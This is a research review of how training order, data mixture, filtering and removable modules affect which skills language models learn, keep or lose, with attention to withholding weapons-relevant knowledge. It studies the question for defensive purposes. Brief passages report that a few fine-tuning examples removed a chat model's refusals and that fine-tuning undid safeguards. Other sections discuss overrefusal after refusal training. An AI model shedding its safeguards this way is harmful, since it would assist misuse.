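The losses below the starting score may partly reflect damage from fine-tuning itself. Each group contained only about 76 to 1,200 questions, and the models went through them five times. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K's standard question-and-answer pairs cut a 3-billion-weight model's accuracy from 83% to 17%. But general damage wouldn't explain why the losses grew with the difference in difficulty.

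Chen, Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a separate model on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH. Models trained on hard levels did well on easier ones, but models trained on easy levels struggled with harder ones. On each level, the model trained on that level scored highest, by a margin that grew with difficulty. Some of that margin may come from testing each model on the same problems it was trained on. The models' average scores across all five levels were nearly the same, so the averages alone would not have shown that the models trained on easy levels were weak on hard problems.

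### Component skills that did not combine

New combinations of skills raise a different problem, because a model can master each skill and still not use it alongside the others. *Laying the Foundation First* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) studied this with word problems that require arithmetic and unit conversion. The researchers lengthened the numbers in GSM8K's test problems without changing the reasoning, so that weak arithmetic would cause more wrong answers.

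In one study, researchers first trained models on large sets of generated sums, with long multiplications written out in steps. They mixed in some ordinary word problems to prevent forgetting. Llama 2's accuracy on the harder multiplications rose from 23% to 93%, but its accuracy on word problems hardly changed.

| Training | Llama 2, longer numbers | Llama 2, original problems | Mistral, longer numbers |
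|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems only | 13.6% | 38.7% | 20.4% |
| Arithmetic, with some word problems | 13.8% | 35.8% | 22.5% |
| Combined solutions only | 24.7% | 41.8% | 32.7% |
| Arithmetic, then combined solutions | 28.1% | 48.4% | 36.6% |

Both models have 7 billion weights. Mistral gained two points from arithmetic training alone, so the skill may have carried over slightly.

The models' written answers help explain the failure. After arithmetic training, Llama 2 still wrote 31 × 25 = 775 in a single step in a word problem, instead of breaking it into 31 × 20 + 31 × 5 as it had learned to do with bare sums. The word problems mixed into its training may have encouraged this, because their solutions also gave products in one step. Without them, the model might have carried over more of the skill, or it might have forgotten how to solve word problems.

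Huang and colleagues then added a second phase, which they call applied learning. They rewrote the solutions to the training word problems to include the step-by-step arithmetic. Accuracy on the longer numbers rose from 13.6% to 28.1%.

With this phase, the combined skill was no longer held out. The rewritten solutions alone added about 11 of the 14.5 points gained, and the earlier arithmetic training added another 3.4. This suggests that practising the components helps, but it doesn't show that the practice has to come first, because Huang and colleagues did not try shuffling the arithmetic and the rewritten solutions together.

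Reinforcement learning gives similar results. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on single skills gave little or no improvement on chains that switch between different skills. Training on the chains improved performance on them, and on the single skills it worked about as well as training on those skills directly. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) recommends fine-tuning on single skills and then using reinforcement learning on combinations. This beat training only on combinations at every amount of data tested, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problem. But the model practises combining skills during training, so the test problems are new only in the particular relations they involve.

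### Choosing data for skills that are absent

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) looked for prerequisite skills by experiment in *Skill-it! A data-driven skills framework for understanding and training language models*. They defined one skill as a prerequisite for another if training on both takes no more data than training on the second alone.

For example, one of their artificial tasks gives a model a chain of statements such as "a is 1, b is not a, c is b" and asks for one of the values. Training on the first three positions in the chain taught a model to find the third in 36% fewer steps than training on the third position alone. With real text, training on a mixture of English and Spanish tasks gave a 4% lower loss on writing questions in Spanish than training on that task alone, although that task made up only a quarter of the mixture.

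Their algorithm, Skill-It, uses these relationships to decide how much of each skill to include as training proceeds. In its simplest form, the weight on training skill i is proportional to

e^(η × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Lⱼ)

where Lⱼ is the current loss on test skill j, Aᵢⱼ is how much training on i helps with j, and η controls how strongly the mixture responds. Suppose there is one test skill with a loss of 2, η is 1, and two training skills have strengths of 0.5 and 0. The weights are e¹ and e⁰, so the useful skill gets 73% of the data. When the loss falls to 1, its share drops to 62%.

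In the hold-out version, the model trained on 59 categories of language task and was tested on 12 others. On 11 of them, Skill-It reached a lower loss than both random sampling and equal sampling of the helpful skills. The mixture of training data can therefore improve performance on skills that aren't in the data.

The improvements were small. The losses differed by less than a tenth, and a lower loss doesn't show that a model can complete the task. Skill-It also used the held-out tasks to choose its data. It trained briefly on each training category, checked whether the loss on each test category fell, and kept monitoring those losses throughout. A developer who didn't know which skills the test would cover couldn't do this. Skill-It also changes the proportions of the data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of order.

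### An ordered school curriculum with the last year missing

Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025) compared training orders directly in *CurLL*. They used a language model to write 23.4 billion tokens of stories, questions and instructions based on school curricula. The material has five stages, numbered 0 to 4, from early childhood to about age ten. It covers more than 1,300 abilities, and a graph records which depend on which others.

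The models had 135 million weights and were trained from scratch, so no earlier pretraining could have supplied the missing skills. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the ratings on stage 4, for general instructions and for questions that test particular skills.

| Training data | Instructions | Skill questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 0 only | 2.49 | 1.95 |
| Stages 0 to 3, shuffled | 3.14 | 2.65 |
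| Stages 0 to 3, in order | 3.34 | 2.76 |
| Stage 4 only | 3.55 | 2.89 |
| Stages 0 to 4, shuffled | 3.46 | 2.88 |
| Stages 0 to 4, in order | 3.78 | 3.05 |

Shuffled training on the first four stages closed 61% of the gap between the stage 0 and stage 4 models on instructions and 74% on skill questions. Ordered training closed 80% and 86%. The shuffled and ordered models had trained on the same text, so order appears to have improved performance here on material that neither had seen.

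Recency could explain much of the ordered model's 0.20 lead on stage 4, because that model finished training on stage 3, the closest to the test. Its ratings on instructions from the trained stages fit the same pattern. Compared with the shuffled model, it rated 0.18 lower on stage 0, 0.06 lower on stage 1, 0.05 higher on stage 2 and 0.27 higher on stage 3. Training on stage 3 alone gave only 3.07 on stage 4, so the earlier stages contributed something, though perhaps just more practice. Ending both runs with the same shuffled mixture of stages 0 to 3 would show how much of the lead lasts.

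Kalyan and colleagues also trained each model only once. Mordig and colleagues found that order made almost no difference in tests on longer chains. Both results could be right, because Mordig and colleagues used models that were already pretrained, and the longer chains required only more of the same skill.

The dependency graph helped explain what the ordered models forgot. The largest losses on early stages were in physical development and digital literacy, which few later abilities depend on. The models better retained skills that later stages kept using. The graph is based on a language model's judgement and contains some mistakes, such as an English ability listed as a prerequisite for an earlier science one. Researchers could run a sharper test by removing one prerequisite from the training data and checking whether performance drops more on the abilities that depend on it than on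 the rest.

### Training on the test task

A model can also do better on held-out questions because it has practised that type of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows how large this effect can be. Among the 56 language models it compared, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, for the same amount of pretraining compute.

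They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead disappeared. In an artificial comparison, fine-tuning only the older models recreated a similar lead. The newer models had probably been trained more on these tasks during pretraining.

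Changing the question format had the same effect without any new training. Newer models had no clear lead on two other benchmarks, which score a model by the probability it gives to each possible answer. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote those questions as multiple choice with lettered options, the newer models had a large lead. When they removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead there disappeared. Much of that lead had come from skill at multiple choice rather than greater knowledge.

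A curriculum can create this difference by accident. Suppose its easy stage is plain text and its hard stage is exam questions. A model trained in that order may do better on an exam-style test because it trained on that format last, even if it has learned no more about the subject. Using the same mixture of formats at every stage would prevent this.

Researchers can also give both models the same practice before testing them. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends this as a standard part of benchmarking. In a hold-out experiment, the practice questions must not teach the missing skill. For example, if the test is multiple-choice questions about six-digit addition, both models could practise on multiple-choice questions about three-digit addition. Practice on different content can be enough, since training on the 100,000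 questions chosen for MMLU also removed the newer models' lead on the two rewritten benchmarks.

Curriculum researchers could also adopt a control from Hase and colleagues, who gave models trivially simple questions in the same format as the test. Accuracy still depended on the difficulty of the examples, so familiarity with the format did not explain their whole result. Testing both models in a second format, such as open-ended answers, would be a further check.

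## Attempts to train some skills and withhold others

A developer may want a model to learn some subjects but not others, for example enough biology to teach it but nothing useful about biological weapons. There is a simple argument that no curriculum can produce such a model. The argument's main weakness is that networks sometimes forget what they learned early in training.

### The coverage argument

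The argument has three premises:

1. Passing an evaluation takes certain skills, and the training data cover those skills along with others that the developer would rather withhold.
2. A curriculum changes when the model trains on each example, but it doesn't remove any examples.
3. A model that trains to completion on data covering a skill acquires that skill and still has it at the end.

If all three are true, the finished model has the unwanted skills as well as the wanted ones, whatever the order.

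The first premise fails if a model can pass the evaluation without the skill. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a public set of multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

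The second premise is true by definition, but some schedules called curricula don't satisfy it. For example, Wu and colleagues' best schedules for mislabelled photographs often left out the noisy images altogether. Such a schedule could withhold a skill, but only by changing coverage.

The third premise can fail because a model never learns something in its data, perhaps because it is too rare. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that learning can change abruptly with model size and with the share of the data that contains the knowledge. The frequency needed for learning also depends on model size, so a developer who relied on rarity to withhold a skill would have to recheck every new model. Withholding a skill this way depends on the proportions of the training data rather than their order.

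A model can also learn a skill and then lose it, and here order does matter.

### Forgetting as a way to withhold a skill

A developer could train the model on the unwanted material first and the wanted material last, relying on it to forget the first stage. Every example would still appear once. The plan works only if the model loses the skill the unwanted material taught, and a low score on a test of that skill doesn't prove that it has.

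A better test is how quickly the model relearns the skill. Psychologists call the time saved by earlier learning "savings":

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn the skill / steps for a model that never had it)

If a new model needs 10,000 steps to learn a skill and a model that has forgotten it needs 9,000 to relearn it, the savings are 10%. A fully erased skill would give savings of zero, and a skill that the model still has but can't use would give savings close to 100%.

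In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a case close to the second extreme. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, then on questions about them, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To find out whether the model still had the facts, they trained copies of it for one pass on half of the old questions, which couldn't teach them the answers to the other half, and tested them on that other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved in the first 150 steps, and to 96% for copies saved at the end of training.

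In the same way, a chat version of Llama 2 stopped refusing harmful requests after training on ten examples that cast it as a completely obedient assistant. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought its safety score back from 0% to about 99%.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can lose and regain facts. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then on new biographies whose answers overlapped with B's but not A's. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then slowly declined.

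As a simplified example of what happened, suppose the model gives the correct answer to an old question in A a score of 5, the next-best A-type answer a 3, and the best B-type answer a 2. Early training on the new biographies raises every B-type answer by 4. The best B-type answer now scores 6, so the model gets the question wrong. But the correct answer still outscores the other A-type answers, and subtracting 4 from every B-type score would put it back on top.

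The network represents its questions in similar ways, so a shift driven by what the new examples have in common affects all the old facts at once. Later, the shift interferes with the new facts too. A normalisation layer keeps the network's internal activity at a fixed overall size, so as the shared part grows, the part that identifies each fact shrinks. Training then reverses the shift, and the network recovers much of A. Subtracting the shift in the transformer eliminated the collapse, which supports this explanation.

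Changes to individual facts build up more slowly and do lasting damage. Palit and colleagues found that when the new answers overlapped with both A and B, both declined steadily, without a sudden collapse. A developer who tested for an unwanted skill soon after switching the data could therefore mistake a temporary collapse for permanent loss.

Longer training on very different material can remove much more. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. After 4,000 steps of French, a model that had started with German predicted the next piece of a German transcript correctly 25.9% of the time, compared with 25.4% when the audio was scrambled, so it was barely using the audio. It eventually became about as good at French as a model trained only on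 French (93.6% and 93.7%).

When retrained on German, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never trained on it, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had started with English. The advantage therefore came mostly from the earlier German training rather than from having learned any earlier language. The advantage depended mainly on the lowest four of the twelve layers that process the sound.

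With savings of 14.3%, the models still had to repeat most of the work, so they had forgotten much of the skill. But Plantinga and colleagues kept the learning rate high to the end, because a falling rate could have artificially preserved traces of the first language. With the usual decay, the models might have kept more German. Zheng and colleagues' model trained at a very low learning rate on new questions in the same format, which may be why it lost so little.

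Developers can also easily prevent forgetting by accident. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data during later training greatly reduces forgetting, although a model still forgets something because its capacity is limited. A developer who wanted a model to forget a subject would therefore have to keep that subject out of the whole final stage. Web text mixes subjects, so the developer would have to find and remove the unwanted passages. Once the developer can do that, removing them from the first stage as well is simpler than relying on forgetting.

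Forgetting can also remove wanted skills. Kalyan and colleagues' models best retained the early skills they kept using in later stages, so an unwanted skill that supports the wanted ones would be among the hardest to remove through forgetting.

### When a narrow skill needs broader training

Training on an unwanted skill makes sense if a wanted skill depends on it. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) introduces a task for studying this, called compositional multitask sparse parity.

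Each input is a string of zeros and ones. The first few are control bits, which specify the subtasks to solve, and the rest are task bits. Each subtask uses its own fixed set of task bits, which the network has to learn. If one control bit is on, the answer is 1 when that subtask's bits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. If several are on, the same rule applies to the total number of ones across their subtasks.

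For example, suppose there are two subtasks and six task bits. The first subtask uses the first and fourth task bits, and the second uses the third and sixth. If the task bits are 101100, the answers are as follows.

| Control bits | Relevant task bits | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |

The last row is a composite task. A network that already has the first two answers, 0 and 1, can solve it by checking whether they contain an odd number of ones.

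The main experiment used four subtasks of four bits each, out of 64 task bits, so the composite task depended on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on a mixture of the four subtasks and the composite task, and another 40 on the composite task alone.

When the training data included the components and only a fifth of the samples were of the composite task, 27 of the 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, and most of those needed no more than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion samples.

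There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Gradient descent doesn't check the possibilities one by one, but the comparison gives a sense of how much easier the components are to learn, and proofs about parity also suggest that they are easier. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer learns the four component answers and the second layer combines them. As this explanation would predict, networks with only one hidden layer did worse. Of 40 such networks, 19 learned the composite task, and those took longer. Single-layer networks still did worse when they were made wide enough to have as many weights as the two-layer network.

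Michaud and colleagues describe a curriculum effect in training where every batch contained all five tasks in equal shares, with no ordering by difficulty. The networks learned the components first because those were easier, which makes this an implicit curriculum. The benefit came from including the prerequisites in the training data, and the experiment doesn't show whether presenting them first would have helped further.

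This is a problem for a developer who wants a model to learn only the composite skill, because the data that make it learnable also teach the four components. But the developer may not have to train on everything. A useful control would replace the components with four unrelated subtasks. If the networks then failed to learn the composite task, that would show that it needs its own prerequisites, not just a variety of tasks.

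The result also qualifies the coverage argument, since 13 of the 40 networks failed to learn a task that their data covered. But chance alone determined which networks failed, so a developer couldn't use such failures to choose which skills a model lacks.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. They point out that developers can often train a specialised model only on data from its own subject. A model that drives a car, for instance, doesn't need training on a large collection of text.

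### Cutting a broad network down

If a network has to learn broadly, a developer could remove the unwanted skills afterwards. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning (deleting neurons). They trained networks on two separate families of tasks, each with three component tasks and one composite task, and tried to keep one composite while removing the other.

They scored each neuron by how much the loss on the wanted task changed without it, then deleted the neurons with the lowest scores. Some neurons mattered for both tasks, and the method works well only if each skill has its own. Performance on the wanted task fell quickly as neurons were deleted, although brief retraining could restore it. In many networks, performance on the unwanted task could also be partly recovered, even after they had pruned as heavily as the wanted task allowed. Results varied widely between networks that differed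 only in their random starting weights.

Training for a further 10,000 steps on the wanted task, with an added penalty, worked better. The penalty takes the square root of the sum of each neuron's squared weights, then adds the results for all neurons. This pushes whole neurons towards zero, which concentrates the wanted skill in fewer of them. Michaud and colleagues could then prune more heavily, and could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

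They also pruned more realistic networks. They pruned one that recognises handwritten digits so that it recognised only even digits. The accurate networks made this way were smaller and needed less training data than those trained from scratch or trained to copy the large network. They also pruned a language model with 1 billion weights to keep its ability to predict Python code, then retrained it on Python. For a given size and loss, this again took less data than the alternatives, not counting the data used to train the original model.

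But in the language model, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as choosing them by importance after enough retraining, so the method did not find a distinct set of Python neurons. Michaud and colleagues also did not test what the pruned digit and language models had lost outside the chosen subject. The experiments show an efficient way to make small models, but they don't show that the models had selectively lost skills.

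### Leaving documents out

The most direct way to withhold a skill is to remove the text that teaches it. O'Brien and colleagues did this for weapons-related biology, in models with 6.9 billion weights trained on 550 billion tokens. They listed technical terms and removed every document containing at least two of them. This took out 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final, mid-training stage. They repeated a little of the remaining data so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

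The filtered models did no better than chance at recognising correct answers when the researchers presented each possible answer separately. Their scores on benchmarks unrelated to biology did not fall overall.

The effect of filtering also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this training over ten times better than models that had trained on everything and then received the best existing safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles was enough to undo those safeguards, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject.

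Filtering a subject out of the training data keeps a model from learning about it, but the model can still use information it is given. The filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. A safeguard that disrupts the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject prevented models from using the passage this way. However, none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

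Filtering training data may stop a model from learning precise facts but not general tendencies. Other groups have removed toxic text without making models consistently safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a technical fact appears in only a few documents, whereas a model can be rude without specialised knowledge.

The first filter was crude because it relied on a list of words, which can't distinguish a hospital's advice on infection from a dangerous protocol that uses the same terms. A second version checked the flagged documents in the final stage with a trained classifier, which labeled nearly half of them acceptable.

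In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They then trained a new model from scratch on the remaining documents, plus others added to keep the amount of data the same. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in general knowledge, prose or code.

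Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's 8.7-point advantage over chance. Because that advantage was so small, the study gives little evidence of how much filtering would take away from a model that knew the subject well. The main risk of stricter filters was losing ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues leave open how precisely any filter can separate harmful knowledge from the general science around it.

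### Leaving out single words

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. A document filter has to keep or remove an entire article about farming, even if only one sentence is about treating an infection. They aimed to remove medicine while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing a dangerous subject while keeping a useful related one.

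Rathi and Radford used a small classifier to label each token based on the words on both sides, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They tried two ways of removing the medical tokens. In the first, the model could read these tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. In the second, they also replaced the tokens with a blank marker, so the model never saw them.

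They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and measured how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, replacing the tokens gave a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods.

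The exact size of the 7,000-fold slowdown is uncertain because it probably relies on extending the trend below the smallest model trained. Compute usually grows with roughly the square of model size when developers scale the data to match, so the largest model would have used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest.

Other tests support the finding that little medical skill remained. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their answers to common health questions were often incoherent or false, and an AI judge rated them at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Biology scores fell slightly, but scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not.

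The lost knowledge was also harder to restore after token replacement. The largest models needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data to match the unfiltered model on medical text as they did after a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford switched some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more tokens than the classifier flagged could compensate, but it made the models worse at everything else, and only larger models could recover some of that loss. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, which could eventually reverse the benefit of scale.

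### Keeping a skill in a removable part

Filtering a skill out of the training data withholds it from every user, including a vaccine researcher with a good reason to use it. Offering the skill to some users and not others would take a separate training run for each version of the model. Some methods instead train on all the data but control which weights it updates.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) withheld biology from a model trained on Wikipedia by directing what the model learned from biology articles into a set of weights that the developer could later remove. It compared this method with two data filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. Removing the weights gave a better trade-off between losing biology and keeping everything else than either filter did.

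*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a collaboration with Anthropic, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives a transformer a separate module for each restricted subject, made of a small group of neurons in each layer. When the model trains on virology, its general weights and its virology module both contribute to the prediction. Training always updates the virology module, but updates the general weights on only some batches (half of them in the main experiment). When the model trains on ordinary text, a random module is sometimes active, so that the model learns to work with or without it. Deleting the virology module after training should remove most of what the model knows about virology.

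The main model had 800 million weights. It trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Since each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run produces 16 models.

Roland and colleagues compared each model with a standard one trained on all the data. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts a subject as well as the standard model did after 60% of its training. The first three rows of the table come from an earlier test on children's stories, in which the restricted subjects were story topics. The last row comes from a repeat of the main experiment with half of the labels missing.

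| Material | Data filtering | Removable modules |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Topics kept | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| One topic removed | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Subjects removed, half of the labels missing | 0.85 | 0.60 |

After removal, the model scores 0.61, well above zero, because predicting a story about deadlines depends largely on general English, which the model still has.

When the labels were complete, the modules worked about as well as filtering and needed a fifth of the training compute to produce five versions of the model. They worked much better than filtering when half of the labels were missing. A filter doesn't remove unlabelled virology, so the whole model learns from it. In GRAM, every module is active for unlabelled text, and the virology module seems to absorb most of the virology because it already specialises in it.

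Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning, and GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. But they fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' test. Roland and colleagues expect that more fine-tuning would partly restore the knowledge, as it would for a filtered model.

The gap between kept and removed subjects, measured relative to a standard model of the same size, grew as the models went from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But Roland and colleagues point out in a summary of the work that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the subjects removed from them.

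The experiment also compared data orders. GRAM mixed the restricted material in throughout training. In one alternative, the model first trained only on general text, and the researchers then froze it and trained a small add-on for each restricted subject. With complete labels, both methods kept and removed skills about equally well, and Roland and colleagues conclude that separating, ordering or mixing the data made little difference in this setting. They caution that the methods might diverge if the restricted subjects made up more than 1% of the data, or if training repeated the data. Both methods withheld skills by storing the restricted knowledge in a part of the model that the researchers could delete.

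GRAM is therefore an exception to the coverage argument's conclusion, but because the developer deletes part of the model after training, not because of a curriculum. The training data cover every subject, and the complete model learns them all.

### Knowledge with two uses

None of these methods solves the problem of knowledge that has both wanted and unwanted uses. The same virology can help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. It also says Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models.

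Michaud and colleagues' parity task shows how withholding one skill could also block another. If a withheld subject is a prerequisite for a wanted skill, leaving it out of the data could prevent the model from learning that skill. With GRAM, the model could learn both during training, but deleting the module that stores the withheld subject might disable the wanted skill if it still relied on that knowledge.

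Tests of the abilities these models kept mostly cover subjects that don't need the withheld knowledge, such as prose, code and general science. Rathi and Radford came closest to testing a subject that does need it when they withheld medicine and tested biology, and biology was where their models lost some ability. A harder test would withhold virology and measure how well the model helps with vaccine design.

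## Experiments on order and the later removal of one skill

A developer can let a model learn everything and suppress an unwanted skill afterwards, instead of withholding that skill during training. Suppressing one skill often affects others. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also start refusing harmless ones, which researchers call overrefusal. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of earlier training changes how much suppressing one skill damages others.

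### Two copying tasks

The experiments used small transformers trained on two tasks. Each sequence contains four labeled strings of five letters, each followed by its label, and then a fifth string with no label. The label is the string's first letter in the copy-first task and its last letter in the copy-last task.

| Task | Labelled examples | New string | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-first | kqzbn:k, fhdsi:f, owrxc:o, vutpl:v | jaegm | j |
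| Copy-last | oebmq:q, ucpiv:v, nrdsa:a, ywhpz:z | gxlkt | t |

Nothing else in the sequence indicates the task, so the network has to infer the rule from the examples.

Each network followed one of two schedules. In the imbalanced schedule, 90% of the sequences were copy-last and 10% copy-first for the first 10 epochs. The mix then moved steadily to 50:50 over 80 epochs and stayed there for the last 30. The balanced schedule was ordinary shuffled training, with a 50:50 mix throughout. Bruijns and colleagues call both schedules curricula, but they differ in the early mix of tasks, not in whether easier examples come first.

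All 100 networks trained with the imbalanced schedule reached at least 90% accuracy on new sequences, but only 22 of the 100 trained with the balanced schedule did. The other 78 kept improving on their training sequences, but on new ones they mostly guessed between the first and last letters. They had memorised answers instead of learning to infer the rule.

Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one task by replacing its answers with a refusal symbol. Nine-tenths of the fine-tuning sequences came from the refused task, and the rest from the other task, with normal answers.

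Both kinds of network learned to refuse the chosen task. The imbalanced networks rarely refused the other task, regardless of which one was chosen. The balanced networks often refused both tasks early in fine-tuning, then recovered the other task as fine-tuning continued. The schedule therefore affected the amount of damage during fine-tuning more than the networks' final behavior.

### Ablation and activation patching

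To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues examined the networks before fine-tuning. Each of the two layers has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately.

Ablation means disabling part of a network to see what the network can no longer do. Here, the researchers replaced a block's output with its average over many sequences, which removes any information about the current sequence. The table shows accuracy after they ablated the second layer's attention block.

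| Schedule | Copy-first | Copy-last |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |

The imbalanced networks needed this block for only one task, while the balanced networks needed it for both.

The imbalanced networks seem to have learned copy-last as a default, which the attention block overrides when the examples call for copy-first. The strings are random, with 50 possible symbols, so the first and last symbols match about 2% of the time. A network that always copied the last symbol would score 100% on copy-last and about 2% on copy-first, close to the 2.1% measured. Without the block, the balanced networks scored about what they would get by guessing between the first and last symbols.

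Activation patching tests whether restoring the activity of one part of the network is enough to bring back the original answer. The researchers first run the network on a normal sequence and save its activity. They then change the example labels to follow the other rule. In the copy-first sequence above, the examples become kqzbn:n, fhdsi:i and so on, and the network answers m instead of j. They run the changed sequence again but overwrite one part's activity with the saved version. If the answer returns to j, that part carries enough information to determine which rule the network follows.

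The score is the share of lost accuracy that the patch restores:

recovery = (patched − changed) / (original − changed)

The copy-first imbalanced networks had 99.6% accuracy on the original sequences and 3.8% on the changed ones. Restoring the second layer's attention keys, which help determine where the block reads from, raised accuracy on the changed sequences to 81.6%. This recovered 77.8 of the 95.8 percentage points lost, or 81%.

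| Restored part of second layer | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention keys | 81% | 39% | 100% | 99% |
| Feed-forward input | 55% | 89% | 0% | 0% |

The balanced networks used one pathway for both tasks. The imbalanced networks used mostly different pathways, but with considerable overlap. Restoring everything the attention block reads brought back both tasks completely, so it could also perform copy-last, even though the network didn't need it to. (Keeping two tasks apart is compatible with a unified representation of each.)

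After fine-tuning, refusal relied on the same parts that had previously produced the answers. In the balanced networks, restoring the attention keys was enough to trigger refusal for either task. This helps explain the overrefusal, since a change to a shared pathway affects both tasks. A related theoretical result in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) is that forgetting damages what the model should keep when the data to forget and the data to keep overlap strongly in their effects on the weights.

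### Order or proportions?

The two schedules also differed in their overall proportions. Averaged over training, the imbalanced schedule was about 67% copy-last and 33% copy-first, while the balanced one was 50:50. The difference in outcome could come from these proportions rather than the order.

In a control reported in an appendix, Bruijns and colleagues trained networks on a constant 85:15 mixture, with either task as the more common one. All five networks in each condition learned to generalise, though more slowly than with the changing mixture, and they overrefused less than networks trained on a balanced mixture. An uneven mixture is therefore enough to produce these results without a schedule.

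The researchers interpret this as an implicit curriculum, because the network learns the more common task first. If they are right, what matters is that the network learns one task before the other, and a developer can arrange that by changing either the order or the proportions. A constant 67:33 mixture would be a closer control for the main schedule.

Other controls rule out simpler explanations. Starting with mostly copy-first worked as well as starting with mostly copy-last, so the benefit doesn't depend on which task comes first. When every epoch used new sequences, so the networks couldn't memorise them, 19 of 20 imbalanced networks learned to generalise and none of the 20 balanced ones did. But these runs stopped after 120 epochs, so the balanced networks might have succeeded with more training.

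The refusal comparison has a selection problem because it includes every imbalanced network but only the 22 balanced ones that generalised, and those may be unusual. The researchers also varied the learning rate, batch size, network width and other settings. Some settings let balanced networks generalise consistently, but the imbalanced schedule still broadly reduced overrefusal.

In the same tests, networks with more specialised parts tended to overrefuse less. The correlation was −0.70 in two-layer networks but only −0.21 in four-layer ones. Squaring these gives the share of variation that specialisation accounts for, 49% and 4%. The correlations combine networks from both schedules, so they partly reflect the overall difference between the two groups.

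Balanced training doesn't always produce a shared pathway. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) trained ten small transformers on an even mixture of two rules, with a symbol in each sequence showing which rule applied. Seven learned both rules, and six of those developed separate pathways. The explicit symbol may have made the rules easier to separate than the tasks in the copying experiment, where the network had to infer which task applied.

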